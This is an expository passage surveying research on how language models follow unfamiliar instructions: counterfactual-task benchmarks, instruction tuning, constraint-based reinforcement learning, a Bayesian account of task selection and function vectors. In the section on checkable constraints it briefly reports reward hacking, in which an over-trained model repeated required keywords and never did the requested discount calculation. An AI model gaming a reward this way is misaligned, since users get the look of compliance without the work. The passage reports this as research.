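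Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, ran a no-text control on a large set of rules that they had invented or adapted. They wrote 25 rules in each of five categories, with ten questions per rule. An item might define a new mathematical operator and ask for a calculation, or set out a modified cipher and ask for a message to be decoded. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Kind of rule | With the rules | Without them | Gain |
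|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical operators | 86.0% | 12.8% | 73.2 |
| Logic | 52.4% | 27.2% | 25.2 |
| Ciphers | 42.8% | 0.8% | 42.0 |
| Puzzles | 16.8% | 12.8% | 4.0 |
| Fictional worlds | 92.0% | 9.2% | 82.8 |
| All | 58.0% | 12.6% | 45.4 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored higher than GPT-4o when given the rules, with 72.9% overall and 82.8% on ciphers. When GPT-4o got three solved examples instead of the rules, it scored 29.9%, about half its score with the rules alone.

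GPT-4o mostly failed the puzzles with or without the rules, so the tiny gain from providing the rules does not mean that it already knew the answers. Many of these are ordinary puzzles, such as changing one word into another a letter at a time, that are hard to solve even though the rules are easy to understand.

The gain on fictional worlds is less impressive than it looks, because Ma and colleagues took the worlds from existing anime, films and games. One question is about the most reliable way to preserve food, and the correct answer is a cold stone from the series *Attack on Titan*. Without the accompanying text, the question does not mention the series, so even a model that knew every episode would sensibly choose refrigeration. A better control would name the series and withhold the rules.

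### When the description contradicts what a model knows

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed an assumption in each of 11 tasks while keeping the general method of solution. They called the results counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. The sum 14 + 25 is 39 in ordinary arithmetic but 40 in base 9, because 4 + 5 makes one nine to carry and leaves nothing over.

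OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it could interpret the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9, and it got 90% right. So it could usually count in base 9 but could not reliably add in it. When it had to predict what programs would do in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When the starting positions of knights and bishops were swapped in chess, its accuracy at judging whether openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

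Familiarity mattered among the altered versions too. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

Other work from 2023 suggested that larger models might be worse at following prompts that redefine familiar terms. One test in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. The smallest models chose the redefined answer more often than chance, but over half of the model families were at or below chance at their largest size. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a related problem in Python, where models kept using two functions in the usual way after the prompt had swapped their names. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions later tests on still larger models that partly challenged the trend, perhaps because those models had learned to ignore the distraction of the usual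 meaning.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem in early 2025. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple written problems in Chinese and changed a condition in each. In one, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the altered problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

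Yan and colleagues tested whether models mistook the changes for typing errors by adding a statement that the problems were correct and should be followed literally. This raised o1 to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1 to 26.3%, so the misreading explains some of the drop but not most of it. However, the altered problems needed a completely different solution, and 32 of the text problems had no solution at all. This makes them less comparable with the originals than base-9 addition is with base-10 addition. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models similarly returned to trained habits when instructions went against conventions they had learned.

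By 2026, models seemed to have less trouble accepting a statement that contradicted their training than following it through to all its consequences. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a contradicting text 94–100% of the time, as long as nothing else in the context prompted the trained answer. Facts that never change, which would include carbon's four bonds, may be easier to override than facts that change regularly, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026). But all six models in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, were still far from perfect at tracing what would follow from a counterfactual premise. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

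In Zhang's altered-physics test, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of events in an imaginary world, inferred its laws, and used them to make predictions. In the hardest world, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. None of the 15 runs passed every stage. The models almost always got the direction of a change right, but they often computed the wrong ratio because they reverted to ordinary physics.

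In an easier world, where force was proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 runs passed. None of the 45 numerical predictions in that world combined the right direction with a ratio from ordinary physics. However, Gemini reintroduced the real law in four of its five runs when it was supposed to be inferring the new one. Zhang deliberately withheld the laws and notes that telling a model the rule would measure a different ability. These results may well understate what the same models could do with a written description.

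### What a drop in score means

Still, models seem to do more than recall. GPT-4 got more than a third of base-9 additions right, when guessing would almost never have worked. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on an original task usually did better on the altered one, which suggests that both tasks drew on some of the same ability. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

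*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. It also tested them on ten fictitious versions of every document, which had different names, dates and numbers but kept the logic intact (parts still had to add up to their totals, for example). All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when answering reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% on the benchmark as a whole.

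If the models had simply been recalling answers, their wrong answers should have matched the correct answers to the original questions. Across the nine models, only 1.0–3.2% of the errors on those reasoning questions did. Familiar content evidently helped in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not claim to have identified. Perhaps models, like people, can follow a story more easily when its content is familiar.

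The fictional worlds in Ma and colleagues' test give nearly the opposite result. With the rules available, GPT-4o was wrong on 8.0% of questions. It chose the real-life answer on 4.8%, so about 60% of its errors look like recall. If it had chosen at random among the three wrong options, about a third of its errors would have been the real-life answer. The two findings are compatible, because Ma and colleagues wrote their questions to have a tempting real-life answer, whereas a document with every name replaced contains little to prompt the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. A mixture of true and altered facts thus seems harder than pure fiction, which is a reason for caution in using altered chemistry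 as a stand-in for an entirely new subject.

An altered task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average and that base 11 uses an extra digit. Solved examples also make a difference. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. GPT-4 clearly had much of the necessary ability, but the instruction alone was not enough to bring it out. This still counts as a failure to learn from a description, because the chemistry reader gets no solved examples.

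Defenders of the models can reply that people also do worse on unfamiliar variants, which is surely true to some extent. In the experiments by Cole, Etzel and colleagues, people were less accurate on new tasks when they had not yet practised the component rules. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in a fixed time, but hypothesise that people could manage the altered tasks with enough time to reason and revise. They did not test people, so this is only a guess, though it seems a good one for base-9 addition with pencil and paper.

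The reply weakens the inference that a drop in score shows mere recall, since few would say that a person who is slow and unreliable in base 9 has never understood addition. To go further, a tester would need human scores on the same items with a stated time limit, and would have to compare people's mistakes with the model's as well as their totals. For example, a person who writes 39 for 14 + 25 in base 9 has made the same mistake as the model.

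## How models are trained to follow instructions they have not seen

GPT-4 could attempt base-9 addition from a short instruction partly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. Pretraining alone does not reliably teach a model to do this. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues explain in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that a model trained only to continue text may respond to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake", which continues the pattern without answering the request.

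Developers deal with this through instruction tuning, which has four steps:

1. Collect many tasks that already have inputs with correct outputs, such as translations, summaries and questions about a passage.
2. Write each task as an instruction in words, usually in several different wordings.
3. Train the model further on the resulting pairs of instruction and response.
4. Test it on held-out tasks, which the developer left out of step 3.

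In one training item, the instruction is "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response is "Le chien court." Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to make the following quantity as small as possible over all $k$ items:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(-\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the instruction in item $i$, $y_i$ is its response, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to that response given the instruction.

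Suppose the model gives "Le" a probability of 0.5, then "chien" 0.4, then "court" 0.5 (ignoring the full stop). The whole response then has a probability of 0.1 and adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. If training raises the response's probability to 0.8, it adds only about 0.22.

This formula doesn't measure whether a model can follow instructions in general, so a model could reduce the loss by getting better at translation and summaries while becoming no better at other tasks. Testing on held-out tasks matters because it checks whether the improvement extends beyond the training tasks.

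### The founding experiments

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on public datasets. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging whether one was positive.

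A dataset counted as unseen only if the tuned model, called FLAN, had not trained on any dataset from the same group, so each group tested required a separate model. One held-out group was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one piece of text supports a statement. For that test, the training data also excluded the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar.

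Without demonstrations, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues chose the best template for each dataset using labelled examples, so the result isn't purely zero-shot. They also found that:

- performance on held-out groups improved as they added more groups to the training, with no sign of levelling off at seven
- training on the same inputs and outputs without instructions gave much worse results
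- tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks, possibly because learning about 40 training tasks used up their capacity

Sanh, Webson and colleagues got a different result for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their model T0 has 11 billion weights, but tuning improved even a version with 3 billion. They suggest the difference may come from how they pretrained the model or from their more varied instructions. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, for example, the user introduces themselves as an administrator of the website Quora.

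T0 was trained without four types of task, including natural language inference, and then tested on them. Its reported scores are medians across all the wordings of an instruction, not scores for the best wording. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Training with an average of 5.7 wordings per dataset instead of one raised the median on 8 of the 11 and made the score less dependent on the wording on 7.

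Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They trained a model called Tk-Instruct on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. No test task shared a type or source dataset with a training task. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, and the same model without instruction tuning scored 30.2. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

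The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Adding examples stopped helping at about 64 per task. A model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as a larger model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). So training on a variety of tasks helped more than training on more examples of each one, which suggests the models were learning something about instructions in general.

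*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used requests from real customers to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these in the way described above. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

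Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections instead, the resulting models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against a baseline, while InstructGPT won 73.4% against the same baseline. The academic collections contained many tasks with short, checkable answers, whereas almost half of OpenAI's prompts asked the model to write something.

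### How new the unseen tasks were

For InstructGPT, "unseen" meant that the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Those customers probably wanted the same kinds of stories, summaries and lists as the other customers. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although such prompts were very rare in its training. This is better evidence of generalisation, but Ouyang and colleagues observed it informally instead of measuring it.

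The other three experiments had stricter definitions, but their held-out tasks were still close to training tasks. Someone who can answer questions about a passage already has most of the skills that natural language inference requires. T0's developers chose inference as a held-out task because most people can do it without being taught.

The tasks were also new only in the sense that they were left out of the tuning data. The T0 paper reports a check of the pretraining data for leaks of the held-out tasks, but it also notes that web text contains many tasks in explicit form, such as lists of trivia questions with answers.

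Training collections also differ in the length of their instructions. According to Wang and colleagues, a task definition averaged 8.2 words in FLAN, 24.8 in the collection used for T0, and 56.6 in their own. Eight words can name a task that the model already knows, but they can't teach much. For example, the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French" would only help a model that already knew French.

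Wang and colleagues' longer definitions come closer to a real description, though their headline scores are for prompts that also included two demonstrations. They separated the two using a smaller model with 3 billion weights:

| Training prompts contained | Tested with definition only | Tested with two demonstrations only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
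| Two demonstrations only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only with demonstrations did very badly when it had to rely on a definition. It did worse than a model whose training prompts contained only a short label for each task, which scored 33.3 when tested with definitions. Using a description therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from using examples, and a model of this size needed specific practice at it.

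### Training against checkable constraints

Developers now add a later training stage in which the model practises following exact requirements. A prompt might ask for an explanation of Markovnikov's rule in two paragraphs, without exclamation marks, ending with the word "bromine". A short program can check all three constraints, so nobody has to write an example answer.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in this way. They added up to six constraints to each prompt, had the model write 16 answers, and rewarded each answer as follows:

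$$\text{reward} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of checking constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are numbers that set how much the constraint counts. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Programs cannot check some requirements, such as whether an explanation suits a beginner, so a developer can have another model judge the answer against a rubric. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with a model's judgements and scored 84.5% on IFEval, a standard test of checkable constraints. Without the model's judgements the score fell to 74.7%, and without the code checks it fell to 76.2%. The training covered only five types of constraint, but performance also improved on most of the other types in the test, though by less.

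IFEval, a 2023 test of instruction following, has 25 types of constraint, such as length, keywords and capital letters. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on these constraints, so they wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 others. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

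The low scores may not be due to unfamiliarity, because many of the new constraints are also harder. One requires ten palindromes of at least five letters each. A cleaner experiment kept the constraints the same and changed only the numbers. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models tested outside their training range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had included the tested range, so familiarity matters even for something as simple as a sentence limit.

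These scores for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, show that reinforcement learning improved results on both tests. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers to ordinary requests.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

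The gain of 19 points on IFBench is substantial, but some of the test constraints closely resembled ones the model was trained on. The training set of Pyatkin and colleagues included placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, a constraint that appears in IFBench in almost the same words. Another training constraint was to copy a span of text counted in characters; in the test, the span is counted in words.

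The AlpacaEval score fell because the reward depended only on satisfying the constraints, which an answer could do without dealing with the request. One over-trained model, asked to work out the best discount for a flower shop while including certain keywords, repeated the keywords and never did the calculation. Adding a reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the trade-off has persisted, and several developers' reports for leading models give only the share of constraints satisfied.

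### Whether the gap has closed

The gap between models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar constraints had narrowed by mid-2026. When Pyatkin and colleagues tested a Qwen model in 2025, it scored 74.7% on IFEval (familiar constraints) and 31.3% on IFBench (unfamiliar constraints), a difference of 43.4 points. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *IFBench* gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, 76.5%, and LLM Stats lists it at 95.0% on IFEval, a difference of 18.5 points.

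This probably overstates the progress on unfamiliar constraints. IFBench and its training constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them as they did on IFEval. A high IFBench score in 2026 may mean that its constraints have become familiar too. Nobody seems to have published scores on both benchmarks for the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap could be smaller or gone in those models.

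Frontier models still struggled with the harder parts of a newer test, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), in which a model writes a document from an outline, with constraints that apply only to particular sections. The test scores both the document itself and whether it meets the constraints. The models may have struggled because they had to keep track of many requirements at once, so the result doesn't settle whether unfamiliar wording or rules are still a problem.

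### Whether the meaning of the instruction matters

A model might do well on a held-out task without using what the instruction means. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by giving models good, irrelevant and misleading instructions for natural language inference. All the instructions came with the same kind of sentence pairs:

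- A good instruction asked, "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence is true?
- An irrelevant one inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
- A misleading one asked for something else, such as whether the first sentence was grammatically correct.

Most of the models trained on between 4 and 256 solved examples, while GPT-3 had 16 demonstrations in its context. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant instructions as with good ones. Results for misleading instructions varied by model, but several models learned as well with at least some of these as with good ones.

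The zero-shot results are more relevant to learning from a description. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with good instructions than with every other kind. Even so, it scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked about grammar, the same as with a good instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had answered the grammar question.

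Webson and Pavlick found that the models did much worse when there was no text between the two sentences, so ignoring the instructions can't be the whole explanation. The choice of answer words also had a large effect. Models learned far more slowly if they had to answer "no" when the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" when it didn't.

The comparison wrongly assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people the same kinds of prompt. With an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, people mostly did the inference task anyway, as the models did. Apparently that task is a natural guess about what someone wants when they present two sentences and the options "yes" and "no".

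People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which the instructed task and the inference task had opposite answers. For example, one item says that a female rabbit is called a doe, then asks whether the statement "A female rabbit is called a buck" has many similar words. The right answer is yes, although the statement is false. People usually answered the question they were asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to judge whether the statement followed from the first sentence. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it always gave the inference answer.

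So the doubt was justified for the models of 2021, although the evidence from irrelevant prompts was weaker than it first seemed. Size appears to have made a large difference since then. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

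$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{usual answer under the changed instruction} \mid \text{correct answer under the normal one})$$

On a reading test, the rate was 95.7% for the model with 0.8 billion weights and 4.2% for the one with 27 billion. On a science test, it fell from 79.8% to 0.5%. The small models often gave the right answer despite an explicit instruction not to.

The decline was uneven. On one set of 180 arithmetic problems, the largest model gave the undoubled answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model a third of its size. Medium-sized models were also very sensitive to wording. The model with 9 billion weights failed on average 57.3% of the time on sentences from financial news, but the rate varied greatly between three ways of saying the same thing. Farajidizaji and Raina had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the task harder. *Inverse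 IFEval* had found a similar weakness in 2025, when models often used bullet points after being told not to.

A low failure rate shows that the instruction changed the model's behavior in the right direction, but not that the model could learn a new task from an instruction. To reverse an answer, the model only has to be able to do the original task and interpret the word "opposite".

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

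Some models can follow instructions after training on responses alone. Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions from 1,030 instruction-response pairs and trained the model Llama-2-7B on the responses. They then used another model to compare its answers to a wide range of requests with those of a version given normal instruction tuning. An equally good model would win half of the comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. The model trained on responses won 43.3%, and the untuned model won 2.4%.

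The training could not have taught the model which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues found that the untuned model already gave a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a randomly chosen one 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did (77.4%). The untuned model failed to answer because it gave even higher probabilities to text that wasn't a response.

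Training on a single narrow task also helped. After learning only to write poems from titles, the model could produce recipes and biographies on request and won 22.9% of comparisons. Training on maths problems gave 23.7%, though training on chess games had no effect. Hewitt and colleagues got 24.4% from an untuned model by adjusting its probabilities with three hand-written rules. One made the answer increasingly likely to end, another discouraged repetition, and the third changed the likelihood of 15 words, including "I" and "should".

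Llama-2's pretraining data might have included instruction-tuning examples, which would make these results less surprising. But the results were similar for OLMo, a weaker model whose developers had not deliberately included such examples.

For everyday requests, then, tuning seems mostly to bring out an ability the model already has. A thousand responses could hardly have taught it to write recipes and biographies, and three rules certainly could not. This also fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that examples of a task beyond the first 64 add almost nothing.

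This account fits some other results less well. Wei and colleagues' model performed much worse when they removed the instructions from training, apparently the opposite of what Hewitt and colleagues found. The difference may lie in the tests. A request for a recipe makes the kind of response obvious, but a pair of sentences could belong to several tasks, and only the instruction identifies the right one. Wang and colleagues' models also had to be trained with task definitions to use them well. In these cases tuning seems to teach a model to rely on the task description, even if the ability to do the task comes from pretraining.

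It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills. Training with it raised Tülu 3's score on IFBench's word constraints, such as avoiding repeated words, from 7.0% to 48.1%, which suggests that it does. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it may be making a rare success reliable. Either way, the model practised satisfying constraints over thousands of scored attempts, while the chemistry reader has to apply Markovnikov's rule correctly without that practice.

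## How an instruction selects or assembles a task inside a network

Instruction tuning seems mostly to bring out abilities that a model already has, so an instruction may work by selecting one of them. Xie, Liang and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from such lists.

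A language model's training text includes biographies, which often go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. The model predicts the next word of a biography better if it can work out that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues argue that the model makes the same inference from a list of people and their nationalities, even though real text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

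### Choosing among familiar tasks

On this account, a model's answer is a weighted sum over the tasks $t$ that it met in pretraining:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t w_t \; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}, t)$$

$$w_t \propto \text{prior}(t) \times p(\text{instruction} \mid t) \times p(\text{demonstrations} \mid t)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the weights are proportional to this product and add up to 1. The terms are:

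- $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}, t)$, the probability of an answer to the new input if the task is $t$
- $\text{prior}(t)$, how probable the task is before the model has any prompt, which depends on how common it was in pretraining
- $p(\text{instruction} \mid t)$, how probable this wording is when someone wants task $t$
- $p(\text{demonstrations} \mid t)$, how probable the solved examples are if they come from task $t$

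Xie and colleagues analysed only demonstrations. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, added the instruction as a separate factor. In their example, an Indian English speaker writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "please reply", but in the code-related text that models train on, "revert" mostly means "undo".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that requests to undo something are nine times as common as requests to reply, so the prior odds are 1:9 against "reply". Suppose also that the word "revert" is 20 times as likely in a request to undo. The combined odds are 1:180. Now the user adds demonstrations, each a similar message followed by a suitable reply, and each is five times as probable if the task is to reply. The odds change as follows:

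| Demonstrations | Odds of "reply" to "undo" | Probability of "reply" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:180 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1:36 | 3% |
| 2 | 1:7.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 1:1.4 | 41% |
| 4 | 3.5:1 | 78% |
| 5 | 17:1 | 95% |

A longer instruction could have the same effect as the demonstrations. Someone who wanted a change undone would be unlikely to write "Please revert with the numbers by Friday so I can forward your email", so the extra words make it more likely that "revert" means "reply".

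Demonstrations help only if they distinguish the intended task from other plausible tasks. Tong and colleagues point out that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they give no evidence for one over the other. "Australia → Sydney" rules out "name the capital". In one of their experiments, models had to name the sport associated with a country. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 20% accurate when given eight demonstrations that each fitted several possible rules, and 60% accurate when given eight that pointed clearly to one rule.

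If a task has a prior of zero, no prompt can raise its weight above zero, even one with a hundred perfect demonstrations, because the other factors only multiply the prior. The model would instead answer with a mixture of familiar tasks.

Xie and colleagues found this failure in small networks. They generated artificial text from five "concepts", each a different set of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and trained networks on it. With 64 demonstrations of a familiar concept, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) was 60% accurate and a 16-layer one was 85% accurate. When the prompts came from five new concepts, the four-layer network could not learn those concepts from the demonstrations.

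Training on five concepts is extremely narrow, so this failure may be weak evidence about models trained on much of the web. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the task in the prompt comes from that distribution. Real models follow the formula only approximately, if at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian learning must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

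### Unfamiliar instructions and wholly new tasks

Tong and colleagues extended the theory to instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task. The formula breaks down for these, since $p(\text{instruction} \mid t)$ is zero for the right task. But a real network converts any wording into numbers and computes an answer from them. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a finite penalty, which they get by moving gradually from the numbers for a familiar instruction to those for the unfamiliar one. The error is then roughly at most

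$$\beta \, e^{-\alpha N + c}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $\alpha$ measures how well each one distinguishes the task from its closest rival, $c$ is the penalty and $\beta$ covers everything else that doesn't depend on $N$.

If the user repeats the same odd wording throughout, the penalty stays fixed and enough demonstrations will outweigh it, but penalties accumulate when each demonstration has a different odd wording. In the "revert" example, a new wording with odds of 1:20 in each demonstration would more than cancel the 5:1 in favour of replying, so each extra demonstration would make the model less likely to reply.

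Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on three-digit addition, using demonstrations that gave the correct sums but had the wrong symbol, such as × instead of +. When the symbol was always ×, the probability the model gave to the correct digits stabilized as demonstrations accumulated. When the symbol varied between ×, / and –, that probability still fluctuated after dozens of demonstrations.

The result assumes that the task is one of a finite set from pretraining and that the demonstrations distinguish it from all the others. It also assumes that the real model stays close to the ideal one and that the penalty is finite, although pretraining data cannot determine the penalty's size. The theory relies on demonstrations to overcome this penalty, but the chemistry reader has none and depends on the chapter using familiar terms or explaining unfamiliar ones.

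A task with a prior of zero needs a different approach. The model can never select it as a whole, but it may be able to carry it out as a chain of familiar steps:

$$f_{\text{new}} = f_K \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1$$

Here $f_1$ is the first step, and each later step takes the previous result as its input. For example, a model that can add only six-digit numbers could still find 1,234,567 + 2,345,678. It would add the first six digits of each number to get 358,023, multiply by 10 to get 3,580,230, add the last digits to get 15, and combine the two results into 3,580,245.

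Each step can fail. If 20 steps each succeed 98% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. If one of those steps succeeds only 70% of the time, the figure drops to 48%. Tong and colleagues' bound instead adds up the errors of the steps, which guarantees only 60% success with all 20 steps at 98%.

The theory's most important assumption is that someone supplies the breakdown into steps. It also assumes that the model gets a familiar instruction and demonstrations for each step. A description that spells out a procedure supplies the steps, as the beginner's chapter on alkenes does for simple problems. The chapter doesn't supply them for the exercise on 3-methyl-1-butene, where the student has to work out which ideas to combine. The section "Writing and testing programs to carry out an unfamiliar task" covers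 agents that find their own steps.

Breaking a task into steps can make a model perform worse if the steps are badly chosen. Tong and colleagues trained a small Llama model on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit addition as a new task. They compared a plan made of steps the model had practised with one that required seven-digit additions along the way. The model did worse with the second plan than when it answered directly.

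### Finding the task inside the network

The formula describes what a model does but not how the network does it. Researchers have looked for the selected task in the activity of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A transformer has many of these heads in each layer.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted what they call a function vector as follows:

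1. They gave a model demonstrations of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new word. They recorded each head's output at the end of the prompt and averaged it over many prompts that the model got right.
2. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
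4. They repeated this for every head and kept the ones with the largest average effect across tasks. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 10 of its 448 heads.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

To test a vector, the researchers added it to the network's activity about a third of the way through the layers while the prompt contained only a new word. GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and accuracy for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the model could already answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

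The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. Given 'The word "daily" means', GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours".

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that vectors taken after more demonstrations generally worked better, as one would expect if the network were accumulating evidence about the task. But on two of the 14 simple tasks, both involving counting, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations themselves gave, even after 32 demonstrations. Multi-step tasks also seemed to depend on activity spread over more of the text, so a single vector is unlikely to capture a long procedure.

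### Instructions and demonstrations use different components

Todd and colleagues used demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The study used about 50 tasks and mainly Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions or demonstrations.

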